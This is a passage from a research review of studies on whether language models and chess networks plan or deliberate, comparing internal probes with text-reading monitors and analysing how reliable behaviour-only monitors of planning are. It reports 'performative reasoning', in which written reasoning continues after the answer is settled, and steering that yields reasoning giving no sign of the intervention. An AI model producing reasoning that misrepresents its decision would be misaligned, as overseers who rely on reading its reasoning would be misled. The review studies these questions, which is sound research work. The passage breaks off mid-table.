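1. A probe reads the model's internal activity over all the text so far and gives a probability for each option. The researchers trained it to predict the model's eventual choice, right or wrong.
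2. For a forced answer, the researchers cut the reasoning off and have the same model choose an option immediately.
3. A text monitor, which is another language model, reads only the words so far. It names the option the model seems to have settled on, or reports that it can't tell.

If the probe and the forced answer become accurate long before the text monitor does, the model keeps writing as though undecided after its answer is predictable. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

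The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mainly requires recall. On these, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. The hard questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. On those, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually together.

To measure the gap, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and averaged the difference between the slopes over the length of the reasoning. For example, if the probe's accuracy rose from 80 to 95 percent over the whole text and the monitor's rose from 10 to 90, the gains would be 0.15 and 0.80, and the gap would be 0.65. If both rose from 30 to 90 percent at the same pace, the gap would be 0.

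| Model | Questions | Probe and text monitor | Forced answer and text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast for DeepSeek-R1 is large, but these figures compare how fast the probe and the monitor improved, not how accurate they were. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the gap would be 0 even though the text lagged behind the model's internal state. On the hard questions, the probe was somewhat more accurate than the monitor. GPT-OSS-120B had a fairly large gap on those questions, so difficulty alone does not make a model's written reasoning match its internal state.

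The researchers also tested how much the later text mattered. On the easier questions, they stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95 percent and used the probe's answer. This removed 68 percent of the text and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. On the hard questions, stopping at 80 percent confidence removed half of the text and also kept 97 percent of the accuracy. Much of the reasoning therefore made little difference to the overall score, even on the hard questions, where the early reasoning seemed to help the model reach its answer.

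Whether a question leaves anything to decide also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had near-chance accuracy at first and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The probe for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, was accurate early. The larger model may recall answers that the smaller one has to work out.

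A decision can still be open even when an early prediction of it is accurate. For example, a doctor may strongly suspect a diagnosis and order a test that could overturn it. The doctor's first guess would usually match the final diagnosis, but the test would still be a real check on it.

### Backtracking and doubt

Hesitation in the text might be better evidence of an open decision than length. Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They compared 215 responses to MMLU-Redux questions in which the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout with 307 in which it was less confident at some point.

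The detailed figures support a weaker claim than the abstract, which states that these turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. The model changed course on 4.5 percent of steps in the less confident responses and on 2.0 percent in the consistently confident ones. If the responses were equally long, about 76 percent of the turns would come from the less confident group, which made up 59 percent of the responses. The true share could be higher, because uncertain responses may be longer, but turns without detectable doubt are still not rare.

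Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses illustrate the difference. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was above 90 percent from the beginning, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question was about a line of code in Python 3. The model first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2, then identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer. The probe's prediction changed at around the same point.

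The timing was not usually this close. The researchers looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence and checked whether a turn in the text came within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a change as at other times. This pattern disappeared on the hard questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the turns tended to come before the changes in confidence. Using a different window or threshold changed the results substantially.

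This matters for the comparison with rats, because the best reason to treat vicarious trial and error as a sign of deliberation is that it comes at the right moments. Backtracking is modest evidence that a response contained some doubt, but much weaker evidence that the model was changing its mind in the sentence where it backtracks.

### Choices that researchers can read before the reasoning starts

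An agent often has to decide whether to use a tool, such as a search engine, or answer directly. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict this decision in two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the model wrote the first word of its reasoning. On two tests, the probes scored an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.9 with both models, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of test and model. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random case where the model used a tool above a random case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

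The scores dipped early in the reasoning and were close to 1 by its end. The probes' predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80 percent of the time, so the choice may have changed in a minority of cases. A probe might also predict the choice without detecting a decision, because in many of these problems the available tools either suit the request or plainly do not. A probe that detected the mismatch could predict the choice before the model made it.

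To test whether the activity affected the choice, the researchers subtracted the average activity in cases without a tool from the average in cases with one. They added a multiple of this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{no tool}})$$

Here h is the original activity, the two μ terms are the averages, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that this steering reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and test. With written reasoning switched on and the push at its strongest, the range was 11 to 79 percent. Pushes of similar size in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

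Steering often made the reasoning longer. In one example, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Qwen3-4B normally called a search tool after five sentences. When the researchers steered it away from tools, it repeatedly reconsidered whether the city name also needed a state, wrote nearly three times as much, and then asked the user for more information. A reader would probably see a careful decision and no sign that the researchers had steered the model towards it.

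Steering also lengthened the reasoning in some cases where the decision stayed the same. When Qwen3-4B used a tool despite being steered against it on one of the tests, its reasoning grew from 208 to 477 tokens on average. GLM-Z1-9B's reasoning hardly changed in the same situation. So hedging can arise from a conflict between the steering and the facts of the request, much as a conflict made the wheeled robot swerve. Such text reflects something inside the model, but not necessarily a comparison of outcomes.

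The steering continued while the model wrote, so it may have changed the decision by changing the reasoning. These results therefore don't show that the decision was final before the reasoning began.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested more directly whether a predictable answer was still open. They studied five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Before any reasoning, their probes predicted the answer with AUCs above 0.9 on most tasks. They then replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20 percent of the answers changed, so the answers rarely depended on the written reasoning.

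The researchers also replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer. On questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, every model then changed more than half of the answers it had originally got right. The probes' results on this task were among their best, with AUCs of at least 0.988. So flawed reasoning can change a model's answer even when a probe can predict the original answer almost perfectly.

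Logical deduction questions, on which written reasoning helped the models most overall, gave lower AUCs of 0.69 to 0.88. As with DeepSeek-R1, researchers could predict less in advance when the model had more left to work out. However, Cox and colleagues worked mainly with models trained to follow instructions, not specifically to reason. They had little success in steering the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

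### The next name and the final answer

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), Han, Kim and Jeon challenged the inference that a model has decided on an answer if researchers can read that answer from its internal states. A model has to represent a name to write it, so a probe that finds "Alice" just before the model writes "Alice" may have found only the next word, even if Alice is also the final answer.

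They therefore trained two separate probes at the same point in the text, just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. One probe had to identify the candidate the model was about to mention, and the other had to identify its final answer. On puzzles built from chains of rules, the probes correctly identified Qwen3.5-4B's next mention 96.6 percent of the time and its final answer 22.1 percent of the time.

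The two targets need different baselines. The final answer could be any candidate, so guessing would be right 18.6 percent of the time. The next mention was always a wrong candidate, so a probe could do a little better just by avoiding the right one, and Han and colleagues used a baseline of 23.4 percent. The advantage for the next mention was then

$$(96.6 - 23.4) - (22.1 - 18.6) = 69.7$$

percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave an advantage of 57.5 points.

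Several controls made this result more convincing. Accuracy fell close to the baseline when the researchers shuffled the labels during training, or read the activity at a random point where no candidate was coming up. To check whether the probe for the final answer was too weak, they added an artificial signal for that answer to the model's activity. The probe found the answer 97.5 percent of the time at full strength and 31.7 percent at a tenth of the strength, compared with 22.1 percent without any added signal. The probe could therefore detect this kind of signal, though it could have missed an answer that the model represented in some other way.

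In a further, exploratory test, the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-4B's activity just before it mentioned one name with activity from just before it mentioned another. The model then wrote the substituted name 70 percent of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases. In these puzzles, a name could come up in the reasoning without much effect on the final answer.

Han and colleagues also tried to reproduce Boppana and colleagues' finding that a probe could identify a model's final answer early in its reasoning. They used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and tested it on MMLU-Redux questions. When the model was a quarter of the way through its reasoning, their probe identified its final answer 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent for always choosing the most common option. The probe's accuracy reached 91.5 percent only at the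 end of the reasoning.

This failure to reproduce the result is only weak evidence against it. The model was far smaller than DeepSeek-R1, and the probe used a window of only 64 tokens, while the original probe used all the preceding text. A related control also failed. The probe still beat chance when the researchers shuffled the labels for the next option, because models tend to discuss the options in order. The researchers did not count this experiment as support for their main claim.

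Their next successful test gave the opposite result. They used a probe that drew on all the text so far to study Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, at points where the next option it mentioned differed from its final answer. The final answer was easier to predict than the next mention, with the probe beating the respective baselines by 63 and 23 points. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe predicted the final answer 40 points above baseline. On questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe usually predicted the model's own wrong answer, so it wasn't simply solving the questions.

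The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on the rule puzzles when it had to answer at once, but got 51 percent right with written reasoning. If a model has to work out its answer in text, we should not expect that answer to be readable early. The multiple-choice questions, by contrast, often require only recall. But the models, probes and reading points also differed, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some probes did not train properly.

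Han and colleagues show that a probe's success needs a further test before anyone can say the probe has detected a decision. They don't show that early answers are usually just upcoming words, and their results with Qwen3-8B count against that idea.

### Learning to write forecasts

A written forecast of where an action will lead might seem better evidence of deliberation than a phrase of doubt. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter agent to write such forecasts before acting, each with a sketch of the coming steps and an estimated chance of success.

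When Zhang and colleagues taught the forecast format only in the last stages of training, the agent learned to produce plausible forecasts without learning to predict well. They call this the format-capability gap. The agent's scores on questions that required searching for information give the claim some indirect support. Training on the forecast format gave an average score of 37.4, compared with 38.2 for ordinary training. After reinforcement learning, the agent trained on forecasts scored higher, with 47.0 compared with 46.1. Writing forecasts made little difference in either case, although overall scores don't measure how accurate the forecasts were.

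The researchers then added descriptions of what happened later to a large collection of agent records and trained the model on these first. Learning the forecast format now raised the score from 39.9 to 41.8. In a final stage, they rewarded forecasts whose key terms turned up in later steps, and estimates that matched the outcome. The reward for an estimate was

$$R = I - (q - I)^2$$

where q is the estimated chance of success and I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that gives itself a 90 percent chance and fails gets −0.81, while one that gives itself 30 percent and fails gets −0.09. The score after this stage was 50.6, compared with 49.1 for the same agent with ordinary reinforcement learning.

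The work covers one small model, so the size of the gap in larger agents is unknown. It shows why a paragraph that begins with "if I do this" is poor evidence of deliberation by itself. An observer has to compare the forecasts with what later happens. Even accurate forecasts would not establish deliberation if they covered only one plan or did not influence the agent's choice.

### When the text is worth reading as deliberation

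Written reasoning is most informative on tasks that the model cannot do without it. Cox and colleagues found that reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, from 65 to 90 percent on logical deduction, so at least 24 in every 100 answers changed from wrong to right. On questions about acceptable social behaviour, accuracy was 90 percent without reasoning and 89 percent with it. Only the logical deduction results give good reason to think that the reasoning often helped settle the answer, though the text could look equally thoughtful on both tasks.

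When a model can answer well without first reasoning in writing, its text is a poor guide to whether it is still deciding. It may strongly favour one option before it writes anything, so a text that lists the options one after another is little evidence that the decision is still open. The model may even have compared the options within a single forward pass, so a short or confident text does not show that it didn't deliberate.

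The length of written reasoning is useful mainly for comparing averages from the same model. If an agent writes twice as much, on average, about one kind of request as about another, the first kind is probably harder for it. Comparing lengths between two models is much riskier, because one may have learned a longer style by copying.

Backtracking deserves more attention, especially on hard questions. Someone who can interrupt the model can test whether the decision was open by stopping the reasoning just before and just after the change of course, and making the model answer several times at each point. If the answers differ between the two points, the decision was open there and the text in between probably helped to change it. If they don't, the model may have been checking an answer it was already likely to give, or only imitating the style of checking.

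## Can a network plan without any outward sign?

A network can plan without pausing, looping or writing anything down. The clearest case is a chess network that does the same amount of computation for every position, so it can't spend longer on a hard one. Researchers changed its internal activity and established that it represents at least part of a future line of play before it moves.

It is harder to say whether language models do the same. Researchers may be able to read a future action from a model's activity when the activity they read doesn't cause that action. Even a plan that does cause the model's behaviour need not come from a search. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although counting in twos takes no planning.

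### Look-ahead in one forward pass

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with an external search that tries out moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes in a position and, in one forward pass through 15 layers, gives a probability for every legal move. Even without search, it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

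The researchers needed positions that a player could not easily solve by rule of thumb. From 900,000 puzzles with a single winning first move, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. That checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn as one, and the knight move makes sense only to someone who has foreseen it.

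The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether h4 mattered while the rook was still elsewhere. They used activation patching, which works like this:

1. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the difference was likely to involve look-ahead.
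2. They ran Leela on both boards and recorded its activity.
3. They ran it on the original board again, but replaced the activity for one square in one layer with the activity from the changed board.
4. They measured how much less likely the winning move became.

They expressed the drop in log odds. If p is the probability of the winning move before the replacement and p′ is the probability afterwards, the drop is

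$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

In layer 10, replacing the activity at the third move's destination gave an average drop of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, the most important of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle gave an average drop of only 0.55, enough to lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

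The researchers also found that information about the third move reaches the first through an attention head, a component that carries information from one position to another. This head, in layer 12, often linked the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that link to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero together had much less effect. A probe identified the third move's destination 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for one trained on a network with random settings.

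Together these results show that Leela's plan causes its behaviour, as well as that its future moves can be read from the network. But the positions tested were unusually favourable for finding such a plan. Leela had solved every puzzle, and in 83 percent of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

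A player who looks ahead has to consider the opponent's reply, yet its destination mattered much less than the third move's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been obvious. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found that probes could decode the opponent's moves, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network used them. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, so their results don't show that it searches.

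### The right move, found and then dropped

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found that a chess network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. An observer may therefore not be able to detect silent planning from the quality of the moves.

They applied the network's final move-choosing stage to the activity after each layer, which shows roughly what the network would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle or late layer, but the last layers replaced it with another move. Using much the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

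The right move could have ranked first for a while through luck or a rule of thumb, so the researchers repeated the earlier tests. A probe could read the third move in up to 79 percent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent of solved ones. The researchers also cut the link between the squares of the third and first moves. They did this in puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move still led after the second-to-last layer, and the winning move lost its lead 30 percent of the time. Look-ahead therefore contributed to many of the answers the network later dropped, though this link does not account for most of them.

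The last layers seem to favour safe play. About 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted the activity in a late layer towards giving less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, it solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

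The network's caution is usually an advantage. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the complete network had a rating of 2,268 and the version without the last layer had 1,670. In rare positions, however, the safe move is wrong. An observer who saw the network pass up a forced checkmate would reasonably conclude that it had not looked ahead, but would sometimes be mistaken.

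### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model writes a line of verse at about the same speed whether or not it has already chosen the last word. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, chooses the last word in advance. In the best-known example, described by Hanna and Ameisen, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues looked at the model's features, which are patterns of activity that each represent one concept, and found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the word. When they changed features of this kind, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

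The change in the earlier words matters most, because a poet can write most of a line without a plan and then look for a rhyme. If the intended last word shapes the rest of the line, the model must have represented that word in advance. Here too, the plan causes behaviour, but the model need not have chosen it from several.

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two effects. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write other words that prepare for it. After "The capital of Texas", a representation of Austin may cause the model to write "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" in between whatever the capital was.

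Their simplest test requires a model to plan one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", the model has to write "an" before "accountant". They gave 458 items like this to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The right article was "a" for 353 items, so a model that always wrote "a" would score 77 percent. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" for more than 80 percent of the items that needed it.

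The researchers found features for the coming noun that were active before the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where the model had wrongly written "a" made "an" much more likely. The same changes did almost nothing on items where "a" was right, probably because the models write "a" by default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The results were similar when a model had to choose "is" or "are" before a number. The smallest models could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they seemed to be failing at the planning.

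The method failed in Spanish, where the noun determines whether "el" or "la" comes before it. No model wrote "la" for more than about 60 percent of the items that needed it, and changing the relevant features had little effect, mainly because few of them were active. In a test with ten Chinese sentences, replacing the features for one noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in up to 52 percent of cases. So these models seem to learn planning separately for different patterns of language rather than as one general ability.

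### Looking back instead of planning ahead

Writing a rhyming couplet calls for much more preparation than choosing between "a" and "an", but the Qwen-3 models mostly rhymed without it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger models started the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the sound of the first line.

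To test this, the researchers weakened the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from a different couplet. The two largest models they tested then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. That is fairly high, because even the best of them rhymed only about 60 percent of the time without interference. This meets the researchers' definition of forward planning, but storing a sound until it is needed would be enough to produce the same result.

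The researchers found little backward planning. Steering the models towards a new rhyme changed the second lines they wrote, but the changed lines did not prepare for the rhyme any better. When the researchers removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it produced the rhyme about as often with the original line as with the altered one. A few features in the larger models seemed to prepare short phrases. For example, boosting a feature for "night" in a children's story sometimes made a model write "in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 percent of the outputs in this test contained the intended word, made sense and adapted the words before it.

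In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families to find where a rhyme plan might form. The line break is the natural candidate, because by then the model has read the first line but has not started the second. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the first word of the new line.

They then tested whether the models used this information. They took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced the activity at one token of the "fright" line with activity from the "fear" line. The replacement had worked if the next line rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the activity in every layer.

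| Model | At the last word of the line | At the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Success at the last word is no evidence of planning, because the replacement there changes what the model has read, and a model that only looks back for a rhyme would respond the same way. The test at the line break is more informative, and only Gemma-3-27B responded to the replacement there. In the other 13 models, it worked there at most 7 percent of the time.

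In Gemma-3-27B, changing the last word switched the rhyme in the early layers but stopped doing so around layer 30, just as changing the line break began to switch it. Changing a single layer there succeeded up to 63 percent of the time, although with only five pairs of lines the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78 percent. Ma and Rui found five attention heads that carried the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When they changed only what these heads carried, 57 percent of the new lines took the other rhyme.

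These results fit the Qwen-3 findings, since the sound in those models also seems to stay with the first line until the model retrieves it. They also count against the idea that size alone produces planning, because Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B. Even in Gemma, Ma and Rui showed only that the model stores the rhyme at the line break and uses it. They did not test whether it represents a particular word in advance or prepares the rest of the line for it, as Claude seems to.

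Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B can both write a rhyming line at one forward pass per token, but only one of them moves the rhyme forward before starting the line. An observer could not tell the two models apart by reading their couplets.

### When a readable future is not a plan

Outside poetry, too, researchers have read an apparent plan from a model's activity without being able to show that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, including Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. The researchers then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model wrote the other prompt's animal less than 10 percent of the time, and in most cases the animal did not change. The earlier words of the story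 may have made some animals more likely than others, which would let a probe predict the animal even if the model had not yet chosen one.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit. The study had GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal across square grids, 7 to 15 cells wide, with varying numbers of walls. The model saw the whole grid as text, wrote out its reasoning, and then chose one move.

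The agent's behaviour looked purposeful. Every move was optimal on open grids, as were about two-thirds of moves on maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The agent always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but it also picked up a useless key in 17 percent of runs. In grids with a useless key, three-quarters of its poor moves took it closer to the key.

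To look for a plan, the researchers trained a decoder on the model's activity just before it began to reason and again just after it finished. The decoder predicted the next ten moves all at once, so that earlier predictions could not inform later ones. They counted a prediction of several moves as correct only if every move was right.

Using the model's activity from before the reasoning, the decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Using the activity from after the reasoning, it was right 66.5 percent of the time. Accuracy fell steeply as the decoder predicted further ahead. The later activity gave better predictions for up to four moves, but the earlier activity was better from five moves on. With the earlier activity, the decoder got the first five moves right 7.3 percent of the time and the first seven right 3.8 percent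 of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the wider layout towards the next action.

Some of the apparent plan may only be information about the goal's direction. The figure for five moves is well above the roughly one in a thousand expected from random guessing among four directions, but a sensible route to a goal at the lower right mostly uses two directions, down and right. A decoder given only the goal's location could pick at random between those two and get five moves right about 3 percent of the time on an open grid.

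The steep fall does not show that the model lacks a longer plan, either. The model reasons again before every move, so later moves depend on text it has not yet written. The decoder also misses the next move a third of the time even at the end of the model's reasoning, when that move is almost certain.

The researchers also compared the agent's moves with a map of the grid that they decoded from its activity. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that the agent often chose sensibly using an inaccurate map, although some wrong moves would fit a slightly different map by chance. Someone who watched only the moves would count every wrong one as a failure to find the way.

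These results do not show that the decoded plan causes the moves. When the researchers replaced activity in single layers at the tokens they had been reading, the agent's choices did not change. The choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or the token just before the action. The study shows that future moves can be read from the network's activity, which is a weaker result than the one for chess.

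### Predictability that grows with the model's own text

A model's later output can also become predictable from its internal activity because the model has already written so much. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for 60 random guesses at people's heights. They started each list with a different number, giving 69 lists per model, and tried to predict later guesses from the model's activity at each comma.

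Predictions were poor for guesses far ahead but improved as the guesses got closer. Predictions made a fixed distance ahead, about three guesses, also improved a great deal as the list grew. Late in the list, the activity accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in the coming guess in Llama-3.1-8B and almost all of it in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Yan and colleagues interpret this as real planning that becomes steadier. They argue that a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to the model, so its early plans keep shifting, and that the plan settles as the model's own output fills the context. In support, they found that Llama was often less biased when it continued a list of numbers it had written itself. When it continued samples from a distribution with a mean of 10, its first new number averaged −1.9, compared with 9.4 when it continued its own earlier output. The difference was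 much smaller in Qwen and could have been due to chance.

The improving predictions could have a simpler explanation. The researchers asked the models for independent guesses but also made them always choose the most likely token, which can push a list into a pattern. The recent numbers in such a list largely determine the next ones, so activity that represents only the text so far would predict them very well, as it would for the model that counts in twos.

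The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers did not change the activity to see whether the later numbers changed. A first check would be to predict each guess from the earlier numbers alone. If that worked as well as predicting it from the model's activity, there would be no need to assume a plan. The same doubt applies to any long output, including an agent's record of its own past actions, which is a reason to look for plans before the model has written much.

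### Routes the model does not take

Deliberation requires alternatives, but the studies of chess, rhymes and articles each followed only one plan. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) looked for information about correct answers that a model could have given but did not.

Researchers trained small language models to find a path through a network of numbered places. The prompt listed the links in random order, and the model had to write a route from place 1 to place 2. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy, with no shared places in between. In one problem, the correct paths were 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2.

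The researchers compressed all the model's activity before its answer into one of a limited set of codes, and did the same for the paths. They then measured how much a code for the activity, A, revealed about a code for a path, B, using mutual information:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information between two codes is zero if knowing one does not help to predict the other. A ratio divides the information about the unused correct path by the information about the decoy, so a value above 1 means that the model's activity reflected the correct path more. This ratio was calculated only for problems that the model had solved. Some models had learned to predict one token at a time, and others to predict several at once.

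| Places in the path | Training | Unused path compared with decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One token at a time | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 | One token at a time | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The models therefore carried information about a route they did not take, though it was much less distinct when the paths were longer. The same method suggested that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. On the shorter paths, activity before the answer revealed more about the second step than the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. When the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the information about later tokens fell to about a fifth by the tenth token.

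This seems to conflict with Sion's finding that probes could not reliably find the rejected route in a much larger model, but the two experiments measured different things. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained their models only on path-finding, measured an average over many problems, and looked at a second correct answer instead of a worse option the model had rejected.

The result is also limited as evidence of deliberation. Both correct paths were the same length, so comparing them would not have improved the model's answer. The model may have marked every place on some route to the goal and then followed whichever link came up first. And because the researchers measured information without changing any activity, they did not show that the unused path affected the answer.

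A stronger test would give the two paths different rewards. Researchers could then change the model's representation of what the better path leads to, without changing the prompt, and see whether the model switches to the other path on its first token. If it did, and changes of the same size elsewhere had no such effect, the model would be choosing by comparing outcomes within a single forward pass. Bush and colleagues came fairly close in Sokoban when they edited their network's planned route. None of the language model studies described here has done the same.

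## How well could a monitor that sees only behaviour detect planning?

A monitor that sees only an agent's outputs, actions and timing can make two kinds of error. It would miss planning when a chess network looks ahead without taking longer over its move, and it might report planning when a Sokoban network walks in circles only because the level is already lost. Its usefulness depends on how often it makes each error and on how common planning is among the decisions it monitors.

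### What a flag is worth

The hit rate, h, is the share of planned decisions that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of unplanned decisions that it flags anyway. The base rate, b, is the share of all decisions that involve planning. Bayes' rule combines them into the chance that a flagged decision was a planned one:

$$P(\text{planned}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

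If an agent makes 1,000 decisions and plans 100 of them, a monitor with a hit rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent will flag 70 of the planned decisions and 180 of the other 900. Only 28 percent of those 250 flags are correct. If its designers cut the false alarm rate to 5 percent without changing the hit rate, the monitor would raise 115 flags, and 61 percent of them would be correct. It would still miss 30 of the planned decisions. In practice it would probably miss more, because a stricter cut-off usually removes hits along with false alarms.

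The reliability of a monitor's results depends as much on how often the agent plans as on how accurate the monitor is. If the same agent planned 900 of its 1,000 decisions, even the poorer monitor's flags would be right 97 percent of the time. But 77 percent of the decisions it did not flag would also be planned, so a smooth, quick action would not show that the agent had acted without planning.

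The base rate also depends on what counts as planning. If choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming counts as planning, a language model may plan in most sentences, and a monitor's flag would add little information. The base rate could be much lower if planning must include comparing outcomes.

Several flags are stronger evidence of planning than one, provided the monitor's errors are independent. In that case, each flag multiplies the odds of planning by h/f, which is 3.5 for the poorer monitor. Suppose an agent either always plans or never does, and has a one in ten chance of being a planner. If the poorer monitor flags all three decisions it observes, that chance rises to 83 percent. However, an agent that hesitates for some other reason will probably hesitate for the same reason next time, so three flags may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

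False alarms also build up over a long task. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent and independent errors, an agent that makes 20 unplanned decisions has a 64 percent chance of being flagged at least once. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, faced this problem with a monitor that stops language model agents when they seem likely to fail. They point out that if two checks each let through 98 percent of successful runs, the pair lets through 98 percent when both wrongly stop the same runs, but only 96 percent when they stop different ones. Limiting false alarms over a whole task therefore requires measuring them over whole tasks.

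### How often each sign misleads

To measure a monitor's hit rate, researchers need to know which decisions the agent planned. They rarely know this, so most available figures measure a related quantity instead.

| Outward sign | What it can indicate | What else causes it | When it is absent despite planning | Closest measurement of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Time spent working out or recalling consequences | Forced waits, server delays, a memory that fails to come | The agent planned earlier, or within one forward pass | In Jensen and colleagues' network, every pause is a simulated route by design |
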